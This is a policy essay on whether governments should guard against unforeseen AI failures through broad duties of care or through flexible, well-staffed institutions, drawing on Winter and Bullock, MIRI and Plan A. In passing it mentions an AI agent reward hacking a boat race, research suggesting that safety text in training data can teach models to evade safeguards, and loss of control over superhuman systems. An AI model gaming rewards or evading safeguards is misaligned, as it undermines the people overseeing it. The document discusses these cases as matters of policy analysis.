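# Governing AI against unknown failures: general principles or flexible institutions

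## The problem of governing failures nobody has described yet

Governments mostly regulate dangerous technology from a list of known harms. After enough steam boilers had exploded, for example, engineers understood why, and lawmakers could write down what owners had to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, by contrast, are new and change from year to year, and even their developers cannot always predict what the next one will be able to do. Any list of the ways AI may fail is therefore likely to be incomplete, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how to prepare for the failures it leaves out.

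A government that expects trouble from AI but cannot say what kind could impose a general duty of care on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They would have to take reasonable care that their systems do not cause serious harm, and if a harm arose that no legislator had foreseen, a court would decide whether the company's care was reasonable. Alternatively, the government could write very few rules and concentrate on building a well-staffed body, with engineers and investigators, that has the power to inspect the companies' systems, investigate when something unusual happens and order changes. The first approach depends heavily on the wording of the duty and on the courts, while the second depends on whom the government can hire and what companies must show them.

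### Rules, principles and institutions

A *failure mode* is a way in which a system, or the people using it, can cause harm or fail to do what they should. Brakes overheating on a long descent is one failure mode, and a driver falling asleep is another. An *unknown failure mode* is one that nobody had described, or that nobody with the power to act had taken seriously, before it occurred.

A *specific rule*, such as a speed limit, states in advance exactly what people must or must not do. A *general principle*, such as "drive with due care", is a broad duty that sets an aim or a level of care but leaves the means open. It usually uses words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". A *flexible institution*, such as a traffic police force, is a standing body whose staff can use their information and powers against hazards that its founders did not have in mind.

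Mobile phone use at the wheel shows how these differ. A driver who reads messages at 45 km/h is within a limit of 50. This is *misspecification*, a gap between what a rule requires and what its drafters meant it to achieve. A duty of due care covers him even if its drafters had never seen a mobile phone, but somebody still has to notice him, stop him and persuade a court that reading at the wheel is careless. Police officers can notice him, and they can also report a rise in crashes of a new kind. The legislature can then write a specific rule against holding a phone while driving.

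The categories differ by degree. "No faster than 50", "no faster than lets you stop within the distance you can see" and "drive with due care" leave progressively more to judgement, and a police force's remit can be narrow or very open. Countries also combine the categories because they have to. If nobody investigates careless driving, the duty of care is enforced mainly when a victim sues. If there is no law against careless driving, an officer who sees the man with the phone can do nothing about him. The dispute is therefore about which to emphasize and which to build first. The answer depends partly on effort, since a precise rule takes more work to write but less to apply than a vague one. It also depends on *capacity*, the trained people, information, equipment and legal powers that let a body act. One measure of whether a body has enough capacity is its *response delay*, the time from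 the first harm to the first action that reduces it.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The statement that nobody knows how AI will fail can describe several situations that call for different remedies. The history of industrial hazards has examples of each, and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of fourteen hazards between 1896 and 2000, gives their dates.

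Sometimes people know about a hazard but not how likely it is. According to the agency, regulators have known since 1969 that antibiotics in animal feed could make human infections resistant to treatment, but they could not estimate the probability. A specific rule can deal with such a case because people know which exposure to reduce.

Sometimes a person describes a hazard and nobody with power acts. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. It suggests that such warnings fail because the costs of prevention are tangible, arrive soon and fall on identifiable people, while the harms of doing nothing are vague, arrive late and fall on nobody in particular. More research alone does not solve this. It matters more who receives the warning, whether that person has to respond, and how much proof the law requires before action. The required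 proof can range from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt", and the agency treats the choice as a political decision about who bears the consequences of being wrong.

Sometimes nobody has described the hazard at all. Before 1974, nobody had described the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans, do to the ozone layer, though the agency grants that people may have missed earlier clues. Asbestos was both an ignored hazard and an undescribed one. Officials ignored the 1898 warning about it, but the agency counts mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, as an unknown impact until 1959.

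The definition of an unknown failure mode includes both ignored hazards and undescribed ones, but not known hazards with unknown odds. For undescribed hazards, the agency suggests monitoring health and the environment for decades without knowing what to look for, avoiding dependence on a single technology, and treating certain properties as predictors of trouble. For example, a chemical that does not break down, or that builds up in living tissue, will still be around to do whatever harm it turns out to do. It is not obvious what the equivalent of this persistence would be in AI. The agency also concedes that none of its lessons would eliminate ignorance, and that too much precaution deprives society of useful inventions.

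The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics. A fire insurer cannot tell which house will burn but knows roughly how many in ten thousand will, so pooling the houses turns many gambles into a fairly steady cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too close to unique. Pooling then helps much less. Knight also thought that a sensible person hardly ever treats a single decision as wholly isolated, since errors in one case partly cancel against others, but he made an exception for decisions that stake a whole fortune or a life. The gravest failures that people fear from AI look like that exception, with no past cases to count and perhaps no later ones to average over.

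Even Knight's concept of uncertainty mostly concerns people who have some opinion about what may happen. Near the end of his catalogue he adds, for completeness, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that one can hardly call them errors of judgement. AI failures that nobody has described yet belong in this last category.

Policy analysts speak of *deep uncertainty* when people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or on how likely each is. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it slightly more broadly, to cover disagreement about how the system works, about the probabilities, and about how to value the results. All of these disagreements apply to AI. One example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most mental work. According to The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025),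 nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether humans could control it.

The usual advice is to choose policies that hold up across many possible futures rather than the best policy for the most likely one. The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* recommends using software to generate thousands of scenarios, so that planners can look for adjustable policies that do well in nearly all of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly advise the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep decision-makers' options open. This approach helps people who disagree about the odds. It probably helps less with failures nobody has described, because modellers can vary only the quantities they thought to include. Planners have to hope that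 a policy that survives thousands of imagined shocks will also survive one that nobody imagined, which is plausible for some shocks and hard to check for the rest.

### Too early, then too late

The problem is made worse by the slow pace of law relative to technology, which writers on regulation call the *pacing problem*. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues' *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* describes it as a mismatch of timescales. Legislation moves in increments, while the computation used to train AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in the three years a law might take to draft and pass. Computation is an input, not a measure of danger, so this figure is only a rough indication of how outdated a list of known failures can become while a parliament debates it.

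Speed alone would not solve the problem, because of the *Collingridge dilemma*, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, a government could easily change its course but does not know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and ordinary habits depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive or politically hopeless. LaForge and colleagues expect AI to follow this pattern, with its full risks becoming a priority only once society relies on it too much to turn back. They also warn that officials who panic about a new AI function may regulate it in a way that locks in features that later prove more dangerous.

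A parliament can enact a general duty of care early, before it knows the technology's effects, but much of the duty's meaning emerges only when somebody applies it to a case, which may happen late. Officials in a standing body can learn during the early years and act in small steps. But they too may understand a failure only when the technology is hard to change, and in years when little goes wrong they have little to show a finance ministry that wants savings.

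The dilemma does the most damage to the case for detailed rulebooks. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a working paper from the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, argues against laws that sort AI systems into categories by expected harm. Such laws depend on someone being able to list the harms beforehand and on companies not adapting to the rules. But a company can split a high-risk system into modules or relabel it until it falls outside the category, while the harm stays about the same. Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as an experiment, watch how companies respond, and revise it. The argument is conceptual and rests on general properties of complex systems. It is stronger against fixed categories than against a broad duty of care, which has no threshold for companies to stay below, although they can also respond to such a duty with paperwork instead of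 reducing harm.

### The question as MIRI put it in 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI-related events decades away, tried to learn from history whether anyone can usefully prepare for AI so far ahead. In 2013 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked Jonah Sinick to make the strongest case he could for an objection to MIRI's own mission, which was that even if AI arrives in the second half of the century, there may be no way to know now what to do about it. Sinick, posting as JonahS (2013), described the project on the forum LessWrong that July in *Can we know what to do about AI*, and quoted Muehlhauser's email. Targeted action on distant events might have no lasting effect, miss its mark or backfire. If that is the general pattern, it counts against narrow programmes such as the mathematical research on "Friendly AI" that Eliezer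 Yudkowsky was pursuing, and favours broad improvements that would help people handle any future crisis, such as better decision-making institutions.

Muehlhauser's distinction between targeted and broad action does not exactly match the one between principles and institutions. A duty of care and a standing body are both broad compared with a single line of mathematical research. But someone writing a principle decades ahead has to guess who will be building AI and what sort of harm a court will be able to recognise. Improving an institution requires less guessing, so the objection, if sound, somewhat favours institutions.

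To test it, the two men listed cases in which people had predicted something ten or more years out and acted on the prediction, or might have. The list in *Can we know what to do about AI* starts with Svante Arrhenius's 1896 prediction of man-made climate change. It also includes Leo Szilard's efforts to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction from Germany, plans to win the Cold War decades later, and Norbert Wiener's warnings about intelligent machines around 1960. The entries from the 1970s are *The Limits to Growth* (a book on population and resources), the WASH-1400 study of reactor safety, the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and China's one-child policy. The list ends with a think tank that the Ford Foundation set up in India around 1980 and two undated entries, long-term computer security research and deliberate attempts to produce revolutionary technologies.

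MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013) reported its first findings that September, based on a few cases, and warned that they supported no confident conclusions. In the most instructive case, Arrhenius's equation for how temperature depends on carbon dioxide still stands, but he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels and expected warming to do good. If governments had burned more coal on his advice, the result would probably have been harmful, even though his science was good. Sinick also had the impression that the forecasts in *The Limits to Growth* had failed, but when he read it, he found a careful conditional claim that both critics and defenders had misrepresented.

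He was harder on Wiener, who had expected automation to make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression. MIRI called these fears naive in retrospect, but allowed that they might still come true. Part of that verdict had little support. When questioned in the comments on the LessWrong version of *How effectively can we plan for future decades*, Sinick wrote that he based one criticism mainly on how he expects people in general to behave, and only a little on anything specific to Wiener.

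If the story is true, the Indian think tank would be the best evidence for building institutions early. The economist Lant Pritchett told the charity evaluator GiveWell that the think tank seemed to achieve nothing for ten years. But he said most of the key people who steered India through the financial crisis of 1991 had absorbed the think tank's ideas, and that this made a difference worth trillions of dollars. Sinick found no source or contact to check the account.

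Readers of the July post had already objected to the list. Carl Shulman pointed out that many of the cases are famous because somebody was prescient or had a large effect, so the ratio of successes to failures in the set is almost meaningless. The commenter terrymac compared lists of successful predictions to picking ten coin flips that came up heads. John_Maxwell expected correct predictions to be overrepresented because they concern better-known issues. Another reader proposed adding failed military planning as a counterweight. JonahS thought "meaningless" was too strong and replied that he and Muehlhauser were not simply counting.

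The environmental cases are also biased. In the second volume of *Late lessons*, the European Environment Agency acknowledged that most of its examples are correct warnings that nobody acted on, and that the first volume had left out regulation that later proved unnecessary. MIRI's list may leave readers too impressed by foresight, while the agency's cases may leave them too ready to act on every warning. A government cannot use either collection to estimate what share of warnings deserve action.

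Better data would help, but little exists. A researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy later looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting* reports that it is difficult to learn much from them. Forecasters seldom gave their confidence as a number, and often nobody went back to check. Many forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. (Anyone drafting a duty of "reasonable" care faces a similar difficulty.) The researcher found that both sides in the argument about long-range forecasting mostly trade anecdotes. Shulman had allowed that a handful of famous cases still have one use, which is to compare the failures with the successes and look for systematic differences.

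## The proposal to build government capacity before writing rules

If forecasts ten years out are as unreliable as they look, a government might prefer a policy that relies on few of them. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026), proposes such a policy, in which governments hold off on restrictive AI rules for now while spending heavily on the people, information and legal powers needed to regulate well later. "Optionality" means keeping many courses of action open. Winter and Bullock are lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation that also advises policymakers.

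### Four assumptions and a fifth

The argument starts from four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Winter and Bullock do not defend this assumption, but it is why the problem matters. The second is that there is profound uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will cause, and how best to govern them. If the second assumption is right, detailed rules written today will probably regulate the wrong thing.

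They also assume that a technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will sooner or later need some government oversight. They compare it to nuclear weapons, which even a committed libertarian would hesitate to leave to private buyers. They are responding to people who want government to stay out, such as Dickinson (2026), who argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws made for new technologies entrench established firms and replace old legal principles with brittle rules. Finally, they assume that building a competent regulator takes years, because it has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and obtain lawful powers, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

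Together, these four premises support preparing over ignoring the problem or waiting. They do not show that a government should leave AI companies mostly alone in the meantime, because someone could accept all four and conclude that nobody should build such systems until the regulator is ready. To avoid that conclusion, Winter and Bullock need a further premise. They offer the rough heuristic that new technologies have usually, though not always, benefited society in the long run. They add that if democracies held back, research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

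The proposal relies heavily on a rough heuristic. The heuristic's record comes from technologies that left people able to correct their mistakes, and it contains few precedents for a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Still, Winter and Bullock ask more of governments than most who argue from the value of waiting. The International Center for Law & Economics, for instance, uses the value of future information as a reason for regulators to hold back, while Winter and Bullock want regulators to use the time to build capacity.

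### A law written for the wrong machine

Winter and Bullock's distrust of early rules draws on their earlier article, *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. Legislators can seldom write their real purpose into a rule, so they use a proxy that is easier to check, such as a speed limit for safe driving. Misspecification happens when the proxy stops serving the purpose. Winter and Bullock took the term from AI research. In a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, for example, researchers wanted an AI agent to win a boat race but rewarded it for points, so it drove the boat in circles to collect bonuses, even though the boat crashed into others and sometimes caught fire.

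The proposal's clearest legal example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies and equipment makers had argued for years about whether people could lawfully copy music at home. Congress settled the dispute by allowing consumers to make copies and adding a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. Legislators assumed that digital audio tape recorders would soon be in every home, so they wrote a very detailed definition of the equipment based on that machine. Their definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, which in practice meant hard drives.

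Digital tape never became popular with households, and the Act was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it. When the recording industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply because the Rio copied music only from a computer's hard drive. The court acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid the law by routing music through a computer, but it would not read the text any other way.

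AI legislation has already had similar problems. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, and within months a much cheaper Chinese model fell below that threshold. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, only one of the four harms in the EU's definition of a "serious incident" plausibly fits the July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face.

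The failure of the 1992 Act's royalty scheme only cost the music industry money, though, so governments can learn little from it about how to act when the absence of a rule could be catastrophic. Winter and Bullock also chose their cases as illustrations and concede that they have not compared how often misspecification happens outside new technology, so their article cannot show how often early rules fail.

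Updating rules faster is not always enough, as another case shows. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials raised the threshold six times between 1994 and 2000, from 195 to 85,000. By the late 1990s, however, anyone could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the exact threshold no longer mattered much. The government kept using the measure until 2006. Besides updating thresholds quickly, officials need to notice when they are measuring the wrong thing and have the power to replace the measure.

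Vaguer wording has risks too. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans using a computer "without authorization". Read literally, that makes criminals of people who share a password with a partner. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms or an employer's computer policy before courts narrowed the law. But Winter and Bullock praise the Sherman Antitrust Act, which simply declares contracts in restraint of trade illegal, as a successful law that states its purpose directly. Misspecification is therefore a reason to distrust confident rules, but it does not by itself favour a standing body over a well-chosen principle.

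### The argument for spending almost anything

Winter and Bullock admit that keeping options open is a rather moderate idea. They call their proposal "radical" because they want governments to spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on it, as long as the measures do not hold back innovation. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting its budget, a 5% chance of some positive impact on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

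If a measure costs C and has a probability p of bringing a benefit B, it is worth its cost on average when p × B is greater than C. With p at 5%, the benefit has to be more than 20 times the cost. For the expected benefit to be 1,000 times the cost, the benefit has to be 20,000 times the cost, so a $100 million programme would need to bring $2 trillion of benefit when it works.

B is also only a fraction of the value of a good transition to advanced AI, because that value has to be multiplied by how much the measure improves the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a good transition is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one. A $100 million programme with a 5% chance of working then breaks even if, when it works, it improves the odds of a good transition by 2 in 100,000. A decent testing laboratory could plausibly do that. A $100 billion programme with the same 5% chance would have to improve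 the odds by two percentage points, and its advocates should have to explain how. The argument is therefore strong for cheap measures but weakens as the cost rises, so it does not justify "almost unlimited" spending.

It also assumes that failure only wastes resources, but a badly run agency can do harm. Winter and Bullock exclude counterproductive measures for this reason, which requires knowing in advance which measures will be counterproductive. Engineers who understand the most advanced models are also scarcer than money, and a government that puts them on a project with a 5% chance of helping cannot use them on one with a 20% chance.

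Advocates of strict precaution also multiply a small probability by an enormous stake. Winter and Bullock reply that AI's potential benefits may be as unbounded as its risks. A health ministry could make a similar claim about preparing for pandemics. Multiplying by huge stakes shows that preparation is worth paying for, but it does little to help a government with a limited budget choose what to prepare for.

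### What governments would build

The proposal starts by requiring companies to disclose information. A transparency duty requires a company to publish material, such as its plan for handling catastrophic risks, so that academics and campaigners can check it. A reporting duty requires the company to give a government office details that would be unwise to publish. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. At a later stage, they would add independent audits of whether the companies' plans are adequate and whether the companies follow them.

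Reporting duties leave governments able to write competent rules later, because officials who have read such reports for years are more likely to recognise an abnormal one. But a reporting form covers only the harms its drafters thought of.

Whistleblower protection partly fills that gap, since an employee can report something that no form covers. But existing protection mostly covers reports of lawbreaking, and a new danger may not involve breaking any law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think it would probably have been legal to release a similar model to the public without warning. They support a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect employees who disclose "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, even if no one has broken a law. Of their measures, this is perhaps the best suited to unknown failure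 modes.

Governments would also test models themselves and pay for independent testers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already run such tests. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish CAISI in law, with more money and a broader mandate. Regular testing helps a government tell whether it is time to act.

Government agencies with different expertise need to set up secure channels for sharing information in advance, both with each other and with allied countries, because they cannot improvise them in an emergency. Officials could also assure AI companies that exchanging certain safety information does not breach competition law. These measures would keep a joint response possible at short notice.

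Legislators would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can revise a definition faster than a parliament can amend a statute. The Center for Data Innovation similarly wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and set up a process for updating it. If-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure once a trigger is met, are another way to keep rules adjustable.

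The security measures would protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a company can hold back a system that turns out to be dangerous only if nobody has already stolen it. Governments would write voluntary security standards and make compliance a condition of public contracts. Unlike the rest of the list, these measures address a known danger, although secure weights would also give officials more options if a model failed unexpectedly.

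Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure. They want governments to employ more experts than current work requires, so that some are free when something unexpected happens. Hiring them is hard because private companies can pay many times more, and Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector specialists whom the government could call in during an emergency. Britain gives its institute about ten times as much money as the United States gives CAISI, and they think even Britain spends far too little. Their interview with Alan Rozenshtein (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, June 2026) also covered Europe's precautionary approach, which risks imposing rules without the expertise to enforce them.

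Last, Winter and Bullock propose that Congress override state AI laws only once it has decided what to replace them with. In June 2025, a bill in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, later cut to five. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023, so the ban would probably have been in place for years without federal rules to replace the state laws.

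### Whether the powers would stay unused

Libertarians worry that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock call this concern legitimate, but reply that elected bodies can supervise the agencies and that testing, reporting, hiring and laboratory security are not easily abused. They are mostly right about those measures, but their reply omits the power to redraw legal definitions, which an agency can use to bring new companies under a law without a vote.

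A harder problem is that Winter and Bullock want agencies to have "appropriately flexible authorities" but never quite settle what those agencies could order. The libertarians have a point if the new agencies can order companies to change what they do, but without that power, the government would have to go back in a crisis to a legislature that Winter and Bullock describe as barely able to pass AI laws.

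A second worry is democratic control. Agencies that can act fast often do so by skipping public consultation, and the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much rule-making Congress can delegate to them. Winter and Bullock answer that governments must balance speed with democratic control, and that an unprepared government is more likely to do something drastically undemocratic. Their example is the crash "Manhattan Project" for AI that the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expects. A surprised government would plausibly grab more power than a prepared one, but they offer no evidence beyond this scenario. Their answer also doesn't address what an American agency could do if a court struck down its rule.

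The proposal's proponents adapted it to address the danger of government abuse. With the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in mind, they leave out any wider emergency powers and suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also point out that a government that gets better at testing models does not become equally better at threatening its citizens. This is a good reply, but it leaves the proposal weakest against the fastest-moving failures. The proponents themselves say that the classic catastrophes, such as losing control of a superhuman system or terrorists designing a virus with AI, call above all for quick executive action.

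The easiest objection to answer is that private governance may suffice. Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed private regulators that compete to oversee AI companies. As Winter and Bullock note, both schemes need a capable public office to license or supervise those regulators. A group of companies also has no legal power over a company that ignores its standards. These points show that government has a role, but not that the role justifies nearly unlimited spending.

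### Who decides, and how fast

Bullock (2026) summarised the proposal for the newsletter AI Frontiers in July. One reader commented that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option, and Bullock has no full answer to this. Another said that *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026, lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and thought this would make it very difficult to build an expert staff there. A further comment was that, after a failure, regulators will need to reconstruct what happened, including what information the system used and where humans still had authority.

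A financial option specifies who can exercise it, at what price and until when, but Winter and Bullock's proposal specifies none of these. They expect governments to act if it "becomes clear" that a risk is intolerable, though Bullock concedes he cannot promise that everyone will agree on when that is. The risk from an unknown failure mode is unclear at first. The company that would have to stop work knows what stopping will cost, while the harm is still a guess, much as it was when officials ignored the early warnings about asbestos. An if-then commitment sets a trigger in advance, but only for a danger that somebody has already described. For other dangers, a named person or body needs the authority to order a halt based on incomplete evidence. The proposal's largest gap seems to be that it does not specify who would have this authority.

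Even a body with that authority may adapt too slowly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens even if control improves every year. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. The idea therefore describes a concern but is not evidence for it. The concern still applies to Winter and Bullock's argument, because they cite exponential progress as a reason for urgency. Starting early shortens the delay, but if progress is that fast, staff hired over several years will still face systems quite unlike those they were hired to understand.

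### Watney's wise and capable institutions

Caleb Watney, head of public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, addresses the problem of speed in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, a July 2026 essay in which he also recruits for his new team. The title comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 rejected grand plans for controlling dangerous technologies and could recommend only measures taken day by day or year by year. Watney expects AI policy to be made step by step too, and he quotes Winter and Bullock with approval.

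His best evidence comes from AI research. He writes that two or three years ago, specialists agreed that developers should include research on AI safety in a model's training data, so that the model would understand what people wanted from it. Many are now coming to think developers should leave it out, because it can teach a model how to evade safeguards. A law based on the earlier consensus would have required a practice that many experts now advise against.

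Watney calls an institution "capable" if it has the legal authority, flexible money, technical staff and practical skill to achieve its goals. This is close to what Winter and Bullock ask for. He estimates that a CAISI able to carry out the US government's own AI plan would cost about $84 million a year, well within the range where the 5% argument works. "Wise" is harder to define. A wise institution knows what it does not know, can do something new instead of following a script, and acts decisively when it has to. Watney concedes that this may sound "a bit mushy". The definition describes a good institution after the fact, but a minister who wanted to found one would still have to work out how.

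Legislatures often do nothing for years and then a great deal at once. The United States, for example, created NASA, the research agency DARPA and a national education programme within a year of the Soviet Union launching the Sputnik satellite. Watney wants tested ideas and draft legislation ready for such a moment, so that politicians do not simply pass whatever proposals are available.

The Sputnik example seems to count against Winter and Bullock's assumption that capacity takes years to build, although founding an agency is much quicker than making it competent. Watney's nuclear history supports the assumption better, since it took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric tests. He thinks governments will have far less time with AI, and suggests giving two or three organisations the same mission, or building technical bodies outside government and attaching them later. He proposes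 these as experiments and reports no results.

### Plan A: deciding the course in advance

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, takes the opposite approach. Its *AI 2040*, written by six people including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 9 July 2026). It presents this recommendation as a year-by-year story in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not step in.

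Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the text, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the greatest human minds. They then spend years using those systems, which are confined to guarded data centres, to work out how to make AI trustworthy. Around 2040, once they are very sure of the result, they let AI control a few ultimate sources of power, such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

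Alexander's main argument is that reacting to events will not work. If AI went from ordinary to overwhelming within a year or two, even a nimble government would struggle to respond, and officials cannot guide policy without knowing what outcome they want. Writing out the steps also exposes hidden requirements. For example, the deal depends on monitoring equipment that would take another year or two to develop, so someone has to start on it well before the agreement takes effect. The plan's term for this way of testing a policy is "scenario scrutiny", according to a Lawfare podcast.

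The plan's obvious weakness is that many things have to go right. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only about a third of the time. Alexander acknowledges that the story assumes America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they normally would. A reader of the project's announcement objected that political leaders would have to adopt the project's view of AI and China by 2028, and that the project leaves out the possibility of a government taking over the AI companies. The plan does allow for one large failure, the collapse of the agreement. According to the summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the computing power built under the agreement would then be destroyed, for instance through switches that the rival country controls.

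Plan A also addresses one of Winter and Bullock's reasons for not restricting AI, that authoritarian states would keep developing it anyway. The plan binds China too, and American inspectors can check that it complies. Winter and Bullock consider a treaty banning frontier development politically impossible in the near future. Plan A would meet much of the same resistance, even though it is not a ban.

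The two camps have much in common on institutions. Plan A needs inspectors, auditors and engineers whom governments mostly do not have yet. To protect against failures nobody has described, it relies on extra time, confinement and constant monitoring rather than a list of what might go wrong. Alexander, like Watney, wants a plan ready for the crisis in which politicians will finally listen. They still disagree about whether to slow AI down before anyone knows how it will fail, and the answer depends heavily on how fast AI advances. An agency that starts hiring in 2026 has four years if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. But if AI is merely going to produce some impressive inventions in the 2040s, Alexander accepts that he is "wrong about everything", and the delay would have sacrificed a lot for little gain.

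## The proposal to set broad principles in advance

Winter and Bullock would postpone most restrictions on AI until governments know more. If an agency finds something alarming in the meantime, it can publish the finding, but it can order a company to stop only if a law gives it grounds. Supporters of general principles want that law in place early, as a broad duty of care, with regulators and courts working out the details as cases arise.

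### The case for a broad duty

A duty binds companies from the day it takes effect, before regulators understand the technology. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that organisations building AI do not bear the cost of harms spread across society, so they have little reason to pay for safeguards. In its early years, a duty works mostly because companies expect to pay for carelessness, which gives them a reason to look for dangers in their own systems, including ones no official has thought of. Their engineers are more likely than legislative drafters to find these dangers.

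*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and that almost 150 became law, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. Each law covers roughly what its sponsors had in mind, so a new kind of failure can fall outside all of them.

Victims of such a failure need a legal claim they can bring. In January 2026, Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a wrongful death lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily before he died by suicide. Garcia could sue without waiting for a new law because wrongful death law is much older than chatbots. But a settlement leaves no judgment on what the companies should have done, so other chatbot makers learned that such a claim can be worth settling but not which precautions would have defeated it.

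Principles can also limit officials, which partly answers the libertarian worry about agencies with spare powers. If an agency has to show that a company breached a duty parliament enacted, the company can contest the agency's order before a judge. Vague wording weakens this limit, since an official can describe almost anything as unreasonable, but even a vague duty constrains an agency more than a power to order whatever it thinks best.

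A drafter has to decide what the duty should protect. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, an article by a legal scholar in Homeland Security Newswire, proposes starting from the interests AI can threaten, namely privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, instead of from particular technologies. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, by contrast, deals with nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes. A duty to respect autonomy would apply to a chatbot, a talking toy or a later product if it exploited a person's vulnerabilities or encouraged unhealthy dependence. The article leaves the list of interests open because new technologies may threaten others.

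Gillian Hadfield objected to this kind of law when she spoke to Canadian legislators about their AI bill. The bill defined harm as an individual's injury, property damage or economic loss. According to the record on openparliament.ca, she said this product-safety approach does not address autonomous agents that will soon buy, sell, create products and run websites. If thousands of such agents destabilised a market while each behaved lawfully, many people would be slightly worse off and perhaps nobody could sue. Kolt makes a similar complaint about the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document that addresses all five of its principles to "you". An open list could include markets and political institutions, but somebody has to add them. Until then, a harm-centred duty is itself a list of known harms, although it is much more general than a list of technologies.

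### What Kaplow's argument implies for rare failures

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual economic account of when broad wording is worthwhile. It defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers work out before people act, and a standard, which is close to a general principle, as one whose content a court works out afterwards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) explains that this distinction is separate from how detailed a law is, since a rule can be crude and a court applying a standard can draw fine distinctions.

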